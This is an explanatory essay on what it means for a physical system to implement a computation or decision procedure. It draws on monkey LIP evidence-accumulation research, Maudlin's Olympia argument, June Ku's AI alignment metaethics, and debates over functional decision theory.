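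Random errors are easier to handle because a procedure can include chance. The probability of reaching any given abstract state must then be the same by either route. Psychologists include chance in this way when they study simple decisions, so a wrong choice can be a normal result of the procedure rather than a breakdown of it.

### Accumulating evidence in a monkey's brain

In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a patch of moving dots. Some of the dots move together, to the left for example, and the rest move at random. The monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. According to the drift-diffusion model, the monkey's brain keeps a running total, x, which changes from moment to moment by

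new x = old x + (k × strength of motion) + noise

until it reaches an upper or lower bound. The bound it reaches settles the choice, and the time it takes settles how long the monkey deliberates. Motion to the left counts as negative, and k says how much each moment of motion adds. The model predicts that weaker motion leads to slower decisions and more errors, and monkeys do behave this way.

Researchers looking for x in the brain have concentrated on the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex. Each LIP neuron responds to a particular region of the visual field. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* reports that the neuron's average firing rate climbs before the monkey chooses a target in that region. The rate climbs faster when the motion is stronger, and it reaches about the same level just before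 every eye movement to that target. An obvious implementation map would therefore turn the firing rate into x.

However, these curves are averages over many trials, and the commuting condition concerns the states a system goes through on each trial. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* shows how averages can mislead. In that experiment, LIP and the superior colliculus, a deep brain region that receives signals from LIP, had similar average activity during the task but different dynamics on single trials.

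### Gradual or sudden changes

Suppose a neuron's firing rate jumps from 20 to 40 spikes per second on every trial, at a time equally likely to be anywhere between 200 and 700 milliseconds. At 450 milliseconds, the rate has jumped on half of the trials, so the average across trials is 30 spikes per second. This average rises smoothly over time, even though the rate on each trial changes in a single jump.

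Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, tested whether something like this happens in LIP. They chose 40 neurons whose average responses showed the usual ramps, and fitted two models to the spikes from each trial. In one model the firing rate drifts noisily towards a bound. In the other it starts at an undecided level and jumps at most once, to a high or a low level. The jumping model described 31 of the 40 neurons better. Where the evidence was strong, the jumping model was better for 25 neurons and the drifting model for 6. The jumping model also predicted much better how the variability of the responses changed over time. The direction of the inferred jump predicted the monkey's choice better than the number of spikes did, even though the model was fitted without the choices.

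This experiment tests whether the mapped states pass through the right sequence on ordinary runs. If a neuron jumps once, no map from its firing rate alone can track a total that builds up gradually. But Latimer and colleagues point out that different neurons might jump at different times on the same trial, so the population's activity could still rise gradually. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* describes a simulated circuit built to explore this possibility. The result therefore counts against one candidate for f, a map from a single neuron's firing rate, but a map defined on many neurons may still work.

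Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"*, argued that the analysis itself relied on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence, and that the jumping model explained existing data less well than accumulation did. The timing matters because a ramp fitted to the wrong period may seem to describe a neuron poorly even if the neuron does ramp. *Functional dissection of signal and noise in MT and LIP during decision-making* reported a separate experiment in which monkeys based their choices on the early part of the motion.

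Statistical refinements have not settled whether the activity of single neurons jumps or ramps. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* allows for more realistic variability in the spikes and still classifies more neurons as jumping than as ramping. But the method may be fragile. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* applies a similar classification to dopamine signals and finds that about half of the trials fall into each category. It also mentions a suggestion that different sampling choices can give opposite results even on artificial data whose true dynamics are known.

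Recording many neurons at once is a better approach because it doesn't require averaging over trials, but for a long time it was difficult in LIP. According to *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, neighbouring LIP neurons often respond to different parts of the visual field, so an electrode rarely picked up many that favoured the same target. Newer probes can record from hundreds of neurons at once. Based on such recordings, *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* reports that the population's activity follows the noisy total of the drift-diffusion model on single trials. The journal's editors called the evidence convincing. The gradual account is therefore now better supported at the population level, although single neurons may still jump.

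### Reporting "when" and "what" separately

In the usual task, one eye movement shows both what the monkey has decided and that it has finished deciding. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) separated the two in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*. Their monkeys looked at a blue target as soon as they had decided, which made the dots disappear. They later looked at one of two red targets to report the direction. The researchers recorded 3,566 LIP neurons from two monkeys over 31 sessions.

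A single drift-diffusion process explained both the monkeys' choices and their timing well, and much better than a model in which the monkeys simply stopped at a deadline. But in LIP, one pattern of activity (the "when" pattern) predicted that the monkey was about to stop, and a different one (the "what" pattern) predicted its choice. The two patterns were almost exactly at right angles, so a change along one implied almost no change along the other. Of the neurons that contributed to either pattern, only 14 per cent contributed to both in one monkey and 27 per cent in the other. But from 200 to 300 milliseconds after the dots appeared, random fluctuations in the "what" pattern increasingly predicted later fluctuations in the "when" pattern.

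These recordings bear on how the map should pair parts of the brain with parts of the procedure. The drift-diffusion model has a single total. If the two patterns can fluctuate separately, a procedure with two linked variables, one for the leading choice and one for readiness to stop, may match LIP better during this task, even though the drift-diffusion model predicts the behaviour. Because So and colleagues did not manipulate either pattern, a third signal that reached the "what" neurons before the "when" neurons could also explain the link.

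The map f may also have to change during a single decision. The statistical model in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025) gives each neuron one weight while evidence is accumulating and another once the total has reached a bound. The commuting condition allows this, because f can be as complicated as we like. But a researcher who assumed that a neuron always represents the total in the same way could wrongly conclude that the condition fails.

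### Switching the neurons off

Researchers have to interfere with activity in LIP to find out whether it affects decisions. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) injected a drug that temporarily silences neurons, and compared LIP with the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons respond to the motion itself. LIP activity predicted the monkey's choice with a score of 0.70, compared with 0.54 for MT, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

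The effects of silencing were the other way round. In six sessions with the relevant part of MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to the motion fell by 68.5 per cent. In 21 sessions with part of LIP silenced, it fell by 3.7 per cent, a change indistinguishable from chance variation. The drug had clearly worked in LIP, because when the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often. Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's activity does not appear to be critical for these decisions. They looked for signs that other areas had taken over, both within and across sessions, and found none.

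Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales*, did find such signs. They mapped the relevant neurons in each of four monkeys, then silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. Over the first hundred trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. The bias faded over a few hundred trials, even though the neurons stayed silent, and in the three monkeys that received the drug by injection it was also weaker in later sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier study silenced too few neurons, so neighbouring neurons compensated quickly. They add that the earlier study's conspicuous moving patterns may have discouraged its monkeys from accumulating evidence at all.

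A third group also found that silencing LIP impaired decisions about visual patterns, but explained this differently. These researchers said that the 2016 study had examined only LIP's role in planning movements, according to Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions also plays crucial role in decision making*. *Sequential sensory and decision processing in posterior parietal cortex* similarly argues that preparing the eye movement accounts for much of the ramp in LIP activity. If so, the neurons that Katz and colleagues silenced were less involved in weighing the evidence than most people had thought.

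Silencing tests whether a physical state affects the output, which the commuting condition requires of any state that stands for the running total. But the test is limited because it removes the state, whereas the condition concerns what should happen when the state takes another value. An implementation may also have another part that can take over when one is silenced. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a part can cause a decision without being necessary for it, so the null result from 2016 is weak evidence against accumulation in LIP.

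Silencing LIP also can't show whether it adds up the evidence or receives the total from elsewhere. *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* raises this problem and looks for earlier stages of the calculation in LIP, which should be absent if LIP only receives the result. A direct test would be to raise the total in LIP partway through a trial. If LIP does the adding, later evidence should build on the raised total, but if it copies the total from another area, the next signal from that area should erase the increase. Jeurissen and colleagues describe an older experiment that comes close, in which weak electrical stimulation of LIP neurons produced a small bias towards their target and changed the timing of decisions by about the amount the model predicts. Katz and colleagues reply that stimulation also spreads to connected areas.

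The claim that monkeys' brains accumulate evidence in some form is well supported, and the claim that LIP populations carry the total is fairly well supported. It is still uncertain whether LIP's own states cause one another in the way the procedure requires.

### A processor that everybody understood

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games. They could record every transistor at every moment, and remove any one and run the game again.

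Removing certain transistors stopped one game and left the other two working. The processor's transistors carry out small general operations, such as adding two binary digits, and the games use these operations in different ways. A neuroscientist who interpreted this result as she would one from a brain might wrongly conclude that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. Some transistors also responded strongly to the brightness of the screen, although they had no special role in producing the picture. The methods found plenty of structure but did not recover the design that engineers already had.

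The study tests whether common methods can find a map under which a 6502 meets the commuting condition. Nobody doubts that such a map exists, because the chip's designers used one. The methods' failure suggests that a similar failure in the brain would be weak evidence that no such map exists there. Geiger and colleagues cite the study among several arguments that unlimited access to a brain would not by itself explain thought. A researcher who already suspected that a group of transistors was an adder could have confirmed it within minutes by setting its inputs and checking its outputs. The hard part is coming up with the candidate, and since any account of implementation faces that problem, it doesn't show that this one demands too much.

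### Maudlin's machine

The remaining objection would apply even if brains were noiseless and we could observe everything. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that the counterfactual part of the criterion conflicts with the natural view that two systems have the same experience during a given minute if they go through exactly the same physical activity. He used a machine he called Olympia to show that this conflict arises if running a certain program on a certain input is enough for having an experience, whatever the program runs on.

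1. Start with a machine that runs the program and stores its memory in a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. The machine moves from trough to trough, and what it does next depends on what it finds.
2. Work out in advance which troughs it will visit on the chosen input, and whether it will fill, empty or ignore each one.
3. Build a new row with the troughs in the order of those visits. If the original machine returns to a trough, put another one at that point in the row and connect the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same amount of water.
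4. Let a simple arm travel along the row and fill or empty each trough according to the list. The memory now goes through all the right changes. But the arm would do the same things whatever the troughs contained, so this is only a replay and doesn't satisfy the commuting condition.
5. Beside each trough, place a complete copy of the original machine, ready to continue from that step. Add a float that detects an unexpected water level. If the level is wrong, the arm stops and the copy takes over. The whole device now responds correctly to any input, as the condition requires.
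6. Run it on the original input. Every level is as expected, so no float trips and no copy moves.

Jamming the copies so that they could not move if needed would change nothing that happens during the run. But the device would no longer respond correctly to other inputs, so it would no longer implement the program. Anyone who thinks that the experience came from running the program must then say that jamming idle machinery removed it. This conflicts with the view that experience depends on activity, since the activity is the same. Maudlin concluded that computation can't be what makes a system conscious.

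In 2002 Mark Bishop added a gradual version. Suppose a robot is conscious because of the program it runs, and an engineer deletes the program's unused branches one at a time. The robot does exactly the same things throughout. If its experience disappears, the experience must fade or stop suddenly as she removes instructions the robot never executes.

### Replies to Maudlin

Some defenders of the computational view reject the idea that only activity matters. A jammed machine differs physically from one that is free to move, even while both stand still, just as a weak bridge differs from a strong one when nobody is crossing. Integrated information theory opposes the computational view but accepts a similar consequence for brains. It holds that silent neurons contribute to experience if they could fire, but not if a drug has disabled them. This reply is consistent, but it implies that two people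 whose brains fire identically for an hour could have different experiences because of neurons that stay silent in both, which many people will find unacceptable.

Eric Barnes replied in 1991 that Olympia has the wrong causal history. In the original machine, the contents of a trough help to cause the next step, whereas Olympia's arm moves on regardless, so the two machines don't go through the same activity. His argument fits the requirement that the matched parts do their work when nobody intervenes, which parasite features failed. Under that requirement, Olympia doesn't run the program even before anyone jams the copies, so jamming them makes no difference to that. But the arm continues only because no float has tripped, so on some views of causation the expected water level does contribute to each step, much as a guard who sees nothing suspicious contributes to a quiet night.

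In 2008, Colin Klein answered by changing the account of implementation. On his dispositional account, implementation depends on whether the system's material has the right dispositions and exercises them during the run. A system can then carry out a program on some inputs without having the machinery to handle the rest. For example, a fault that would show up only after a negative signal doesn't stop an evidence counter from carrying out its procedure on two positive signals. Idle copies are likewise irrelevant to what Olympia is doing, so the conflict with the natural view disappears.

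Klein's account still excludes Putnam's rock, because the rock lacks the right dispositions. It also need not count Olympia as running the program, since an arm that follows a list seems to exercise different dispositions from a machine that reads its troughs. But the account loses part of what made the criterion useful, because it can't distinguish between two procedures during a run if they differ only in entries that the run doesn't use. For example, the counter might equally be carrying out a procedure that treats negative signals in some other way.

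This seems acceptable for a theory of experience but a serious drawback for cognitive science. An experience is an event, and it is reasonable to want it to depend on what is happening at the time. But when psychologists say that a child can compare pairs of objects, they attribute an ability to her, and an ability consists partly in what she would do with pairs she has not seen. A criterion for abilities should therefore require a system to conform even to entries it never uses.

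### Judging whether a brain or machine is conscious

Suppose running a certain procedure is enough for consciousness, and an investigator wants to know whether a particular system implements it. If the full criterion is correct, a complete record of the system's activity will not settle the question, because two systems with the same record can differ in their unused parts. The investigator also needs to know the wiring or the code.

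If Klein is right, an investigator can ignore the unused parts. But she still has to find out which dispositions the active parts exercise, and a record of the activity doesn't show this directly. Kanai and Ma's intrinsic functionalism is consistent with the full criterion here, since it counts a system's responses to disturbance as part of its organization.

Noise makes the problem worse on either view. No brain will run the procedure exactly, so we need to decide how close is close enough. An engineer can choose a measure of error to suit her purpose, but whether a patient is conscious shouldn't depend on whether a doctor prefers average error to worst-case error. A defender of the computational view would have to find a measure fixed by nature, or accept that consciousness comes in degrees or has vague boundaries.

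The work on LIP suggests that such judgements are a long way off for brains. Neuroscientists have proposed a precise procedure for one simple decision, recorded thousands of neurons and silenced LIP in several laboratories, but they still disagree about whether LIP runs the procedure or receives its results. Nobody has a comparably precise candidate for the procedure that would make a brain conscious. Investigators could at least inspect and change everything in a computer, so their main obstacles would be the lack of a candidate and the dispute over unused parts, which no experiment on the machine would resolve.

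## Can the criterion single out one decision procedure?

Even if everyone agreed on which implementation maps to allow, one system could satisfy the commuting condition for several procedures, just as one gate can compute both AND and OR. Decision procedures have an extra source of ambiguity because an agent's choices depend on its beliefs and values together, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other.

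### Beliefs and values that cancel out

Two agents decide each morning whether to take an umbrella. Before seeing any evidence, the first agent gives rain odds of 1:1. Its loss is 1 if it takes the umbrella, whatever the weather. If it goes without, its loss is 4 in rain and 0 in dry weather. The second agent gives rain odds of 1:3 before seeing any evidence, but its losses in rain are three times as large, at 3 with the umbrella and 12 without. Its losses in dry weather are the same as the first agent's.

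| Evidence | Agent | Probability of rain | Expected cost with umbrella | Expected cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| None | Two | 1/4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 to 1 in favour of dry | One | 1/6 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 to 1 in favour of dry | Two | 1/16 | 1.13 | 0.75 |

With no evidence, both agents take the umbrella. When the evidence favours dry weather by 5 to 1, neither does.

They also agree after any other evidence. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies both agents' odds of rain by the same factor, so agent two's odds are always a third of agent one's. Tripling the costs in rain makes up for this exactly, and both agents leave the umbrella at home once the evidence favours dry weather by more than 3 to 1. If agent one's probability of rain is p, agent two's is

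p / (3 − 2p).

The formula turns 1/2 into 1/4 and 1/6 into 1/16, and it is reversible, so we can recover either agent's belief from the other's.

Suppose a device stores the evidence it receives and then moves a lever to "umbrella" or "no umbrella". One map takes the stored state to agent one's probability of rain. A second map also applies the formula, which converts that probability to agent two's. If the device commutes with agent one's procedure under the first map, it also commutes with agent two's under the second, because converting a probability before or after updating it gives the same result.

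Interventions don't separate the two readings. Suppose an experimenter forces the device into the state it would reach after evidence of 5 to 1 for dry weather. This sets the probability of rain to 1/6 if the device is agent one and to 1/16 if it is agent two, and either way the lever should move to "no umbrella". We could also follow Chalmers and require a separate part of the device to store the loss from going without an umbrella in rain. Halving the stored quantity would reduce the loss from 4 to 2 for agent one and from 12 to 6 for agent two, and both agents would then take the umbrella only when the evidence favoured rain. Mallah's limits on information don't help either, since each part of the device carries the same information under both readings.

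We can replace 3 with any positive number k, dividing the odds of rain by k and multiplying the costs in rain by k, so the device commutes with infinitely many procedures. The criterion still excludes many others. For example, an agent with odds of 1:1 for whom being without an umbrella costs only 2 in rain would leave it at home when the evidence favoured dry weather by 2 to 1, whereas the device would take it. The device's behaviour fixes how strongly each piece of evidence counts and how the odds and costs combine, but not the odds and costs separately.

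### What would separate the two agents

Offering the agents more choices doesn't help single out one procedure. For example, a bet could win 1 if it rains and lose 1 if it stays dry. Agent one is indifferent because it considers the two outcomes equally likely. Agent two expects to win only a quarter of the time, but it values a win in rain at 3, so it is also indifferent.

We can tell the agents apart by assuming that carrying an umbrella is equally annoying in any weather, which is true only of agent one. Decision theorists often make a similar assumption when they infer probabilities from choices. It is reasonable for many goods, but it concerns what the agent values, and the device's transitions don't support it over the alternative.

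We could instead assume that the agent's beliefs are accurate. If it rains on half of all mornings, this assumption favours agent one, but it also prevents us from ever finding that an agent has the right values and mistaken beliefs. We could also ask the agent. A person who sincerely says "the chance of rain is 50 per cent" is probably agent one, because the words already have a meaning in English. A light on the device that comes on in the same state is weaker evidence, because we have to decide what the light means.

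The difference matters when somebody wants to act on an agent's values using better information. Suppose a town could build a shelter. When it rains, agent one would gain 1 from it and agent two would gain 3, but when it is dry, either agent would lose 2. Both agents would reject the shelter by their own beliefs. A planner who knows that the chance of rain is 50 per cent would also reject it for agent one, whose average gain of 0.5 is less than the average loss of 1. But she should build it for agent two, whose average gain is 1.5 against the same loss. She can't find out which agent she is dealing with by testing whether the diagram commutes.

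### Ku's proposal for choosing among procedures

June Ku faces the planner's problem in trying to define a goal for artificial intelligence in terms of human values. Her *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. An AI would use this model to work out each brain's decision algorithm, including its beliefs and utilities, and then what the person would value if they followed their own standards better. A further rule would combine different people's values.

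Her account of the first step contains a commuting condition. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, also by Ku, an implementation function must assign a state of the algorithm to each state of the brain. There are then two ways to get from the brain's state to a decision, and both must always give the same result. Ku also says that the test covers the brain's responses to all possible inputs.

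Ku doesn't expect this condition to pick out one algorithm. She selects the one that best meets several further demands:

- It should greatly compress the brain's transition function, which means describing the brain's causal workings briefly.
- Its beliefs should be probabilistically coherent.
- It should be instrumentally rational, so that its decisions serve its utilities. This includes decisions about what to value and how to decide.
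- It should be ambitious, explaining as much of the brain as possible.

In a discussion of her 2021 talk, *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku describes the approach as combining Chalmers's account of implementation with Dennett's idea of treating something as an agent.

These demands would exclude many of the strange cases. A map that needs a separate entry for every combination of inputs, like the one in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, offers little compression if we count its length. The demand for rationality is also a reason to prefer an algorithm with sensible beliefs to one that merely copies a sequence of brain states.

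They work less well in the umbrella example. Both agents update by Bayes' rule, minimize their expected costs and fit the same behaviour, so only compression could separate them. But which agent has the simpler costs depends on the units. In the original units, agent one seems simpler because its umbrella costs the same in all weather. If we measure costs in rain in units three times as large, agent two's umbrella costs 1 in any weather and going without it in rain costs 4, while agent one's umbrella costs 1/3 in rain and 1 in dry weather. Agent two then has the simpler costs, although agent one still has the simpler odds.

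Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of simplicity, has the same weakness. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given description, so it depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount. This can change which candidate is simplest when the lengths are close, but not when one candidate is vastly simpler than the others. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable in general. Ku says it is the only uncomputable part of her code that she knows of, and that a finite approximation could replace it.

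The demands may also conflict. An algorithm that explains more of the brain may need a longer description, and one that includes a person's bad habits may fit her better but imply that she is less rational. A commenter on Ku's summary objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in someone's values that doesn't come from satisfying her own higher-order standards for deciding. This rule is clear once we know her standards, but they are part of the algorithm we are trying to identify.

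In the 2021 discussion, a commenter raised the case of a thermostat in which a metal spring opens or closes a switch. The commenter argued that we can't say what the thermostat is trying to achieve until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku answered that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, while a brain's thoughts refer to outside things when its reasoning is best explained by content such as "the cause of this sensation". The commenter then asked for whom this would be a better explanation, since a being that could predict every particle in the brain would have no use for beliefs or desires.

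Ku's theory offers a partial answer, because the length of a description in a given language doesn't depend on who reads it. But someone still has to choose the language and decide how to weight each demand. Her proposal is best understood as a way of ranking the procedures that commute with a brain. The ranking may place one procedure clearly first, but the commuting condition doesn't guarantee this.

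### A theory that depends on who runs what

The umbrella problem is less serious for an agent who only wants to know what to do, because both readings recommend the same choice. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, raises a different problem because an agent needs to know which other systems run her decision function. The theory tells her to consider what would follow if that function gave a certain output wherever it runs.

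The usual illustration is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because her choice can't affect what is already in the boxes. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box if the predictor relied on her decision function, for example by simulating her.

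Alexander Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, defines the value of an option a as

the sum over s of P(s ‖ δ selects a) × V(a, s).

Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, V(a, s) is the value of choosing a in state s, and δ is the agent's decision function. P(s ‖ δ selects a) is the probability that s would hold if the function selected a. Causal decision theory uses the same formula with "the agent does a" in place of "δ selects a". If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, then under functional decision theory taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

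The theory does not treat every correlation between a choice and an outcome as relevant to the decision. In another standard case, smoking is harmless, but a brain lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Smokers get cancer more often, but a person's decision function has no influence on whether she was born with the lesion, so smoking is permissible under the theory. The theory must therefore distinguish events that depend on her decision function from events that are merely correlated with her choice.

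### MacAskill's two calculators

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that no objective fact establishes this difference. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. For 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator displays 5 and the foreign one displays −5.

If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer, so it runs a different algorithm. But if the foreign sign marks positive numbers, both calculators add, and they differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that there are just two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret their outputs. The same would be true of an agent and a predictor's simulation of her. She should take one box under one interpretation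 and both under another, and the choice of interpretation is arbitrary.

MacAskill adds that most accounts of physical computation rely on maps, and that many maps may fit one process. If some process in the US economy had the same structure as the agent's algorithm, then under functional decision theory she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice. He says the best response would be a convincing account of when two processes run the same algorithm.

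One commenter on the essay replied that the calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that their states correspond one to one and behave the same way. An English-speaking agent can likewise consider what follows if she outputs "two-box" and a French simulation outputs "deux boîtes". The agent and the simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but those differences don't affect what goes into the box.

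This reply seems right about the calculators. It matters to the agent which physical event in the simulation goes with her taking one box, and whether that event leads the predictor to fill the opaque box. Renaming the event changes neither fact. If the predictor misread the simulation's output and filled the box for people who take both, she would have a good reason to take both, but that reason would come from how the predictor responds to the simulation.

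The commuting condition explains why the notation is harmless. The ordinary calculator implements addition under a map that reads signs as usual, and the foreign one implements addition under a map that reverses them. If we exchange the maps, both implement "add and reverse the sign", so they share a procedure whichever name we give it. They appear to run different algorithms only if we read both displays in the same way.

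The economy is a harder case. Every system implements the procedure with only one state, so the agent and the economy share at least that one. The agent needs a shared procedure detailed enough to produce her choice. She also needs a limit on the maps, because many unrelated systems may qualify if any map is allowed. A coincidental resemblance over one period wouldn't satisfy the commuting condition. If part of the economy did respond to every input as she does, under a simple map, it would be less absurd to treat its output as linked to hers.

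Commutation is therefore a relation between a system, a procedure and a map. Whether the relation holds is objective, and so is whether two systems share a given procedure under given maps. But commutation doesn't determine which procedure is *the* algorithm that a system runs. To answer MacAskill fully, a defender of functional decision theory has to justify a class of permitted maps for some reason beyond the fact that they give the desired recommendations.

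Abram Demski, who defends related theories, replied in comments on MacAskill's essay that we also need facts about which computations are running for other purposes, such as saying whether an organism is suffering. He thinks a satisfactory account should not imply that very many processes run very many algorithms at once. His reply shows that people who explain minds by computation share the problem, but not that the required fact exists.

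Demski also suggested that claims about what would follow from a different output might be subjective, like the probabilities an agent starts with. That fits well with a relation that depends on a chosen map. But two people with the same evidence could then choose different maps and disagree about whether to take one box, without either making a mistake. Demski grants that more indeterminacy is worse than less.

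Kocurek represents a decision algorithm as a function from decision situations and options to values, and sets aside finer distinctions between algorithms that give the same results. On this approach, a simulation that reaches the agent's answers by a different internal process still runs her algorithm. Much of the dispute about internal structure is then irrelevant to functional decision theory, though it still matters for theories of mind. The approach still requires a map for the simulation's inputs and outputs.

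### When the copy isn't exact

A predictor doesn't need an exact copy of the agent. MacAskill imagines one that knows only whether the agent is Scottish or English and bases its prediction on that, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Functional decision theory would then treat the prediction as merely correlated with the agent's choice and recommend taking both boxes. A series of intermediate cases connects this rule of thumb to a full simulation, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change somewhere along the series could alter what is rational.

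One reply in the comments was that decisions often flip when a quantity crosses a threshold. A tiny change in price can determine which of two hotels is the better choice. In Newcomb's problem, let c be the probability that the prediction would change along with the agent's output. If it would change, taking one box leaves her $999,000 better off. If it would not, taking both gains her $1,000. On average, taking one box is better whenever

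c × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

or when c is above 0.1 per cent. The sudden change in the recommendation is therefore no mystery, and a rough estimate of c would usually be enough. But we still need to know what c is a probability of.

Near-copies became a central topic when the debate resumed in the summer of 2026. Critics asked what it would mean for one person's output to change her brother's, or for the output of one version of an AI system to change the next version's. An algorithm's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so an agent imagining a different output has to suppose that a mathematical truth is false and then ask which others would also be false. The critics doubted that this question has an answer.

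They also argued that statistical correlation can't provide one, because the theory would then imply that people shouldn't smoke in the lesion case. Counting only correlations between algorithms doesn't help, because a program might check people for the lesion and make those who have it both more likely to smoke and less healthy.

One defender answered that an agent can assume her own program gives a certain output and see what she can prove about the other program. If the other is the same program in a different notation, she can prove that it gives the corresponding output. This is a good test for translated copies, including the two calculators. It is less promising for programs that differ in more than notation, because she may not be able to prove anything useful about them.

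The evidence counter shows what is missing. The worn counter, which ignores a negative signal when its count is +1, can reach the same decision as a sound counter. Given the signals "+ − + +", the sound counter goes through 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the worn one goes through 1, 1, 2 and 2, so both accept. If the sound counter's procedure had not accepted, would the worn counter still have accepted?

The answer depends on which entry in the procedure's table we imagine changing. If a positive signal at +1 left the count at +1, and we made the same change to the worn counter, neither counter would accept. If instead a negative signal at +1 took the count to −1, the sound counter would go through 1, −1, 0 and 1 and not accept. This is the one entry on which the two counters already differ, so we have no obvious reason to change it in the worn counter too. If we don't, the worn counter still accepts.

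The commuting condition doesn't determine which of these answers is right. It concerns what a system does when its input or internal state changes while the procedure stays the same, whereas functional decision theory asks what would happen if the procedure itself gave a different output. This difference is easy to handle for exact copies, because one change to the shared procedure applies to both. For near-copies, we could use a measure of approximate abstraction to establish that the worn counter matches nine entries out of ten, but not to determine which changes carry over.

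Kocurek offers a way to avoid the impossible supposition for most human agents. We can take "the agent's decision algorithm" to mean whichever algorithm she has in each possible situation. Supposing that it selects a different option then means supposing that she has a different algorithm, which is possible. A predictor who simulates whatever algorithm she has would simulate the different one. For her brother, the question becomes the ordinary one of whether what made her algorithm different would also have changed his. This may not work for an artificial agent that knows its own source code and is certain that it would keep the same algorithm. Kocurek thinks this harder version of the problem is also solvable, though he leaves open which solution is best.

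Defenders have also tried to make the theory depend less on the disputed facts. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (July 2026) concedes that the theory may have problems with its definitions, but argues that well-defined variants can achieve what the theory attempted. It adds that when predictors predict what an agent would do in situations that may not arise, the problem becomes partly one of game theory, as in the old question of whether to pay a blackmailer. *Decision theory and metaphysics* (2026) argues that the theory's practical recommendations follow more naturally from an ordinary framework it calls "commitment theory", and that only the full view requires claims about metaphysics. If so, an agent could follow much of the theory's advice without first finding out which other systems run her algorithm.
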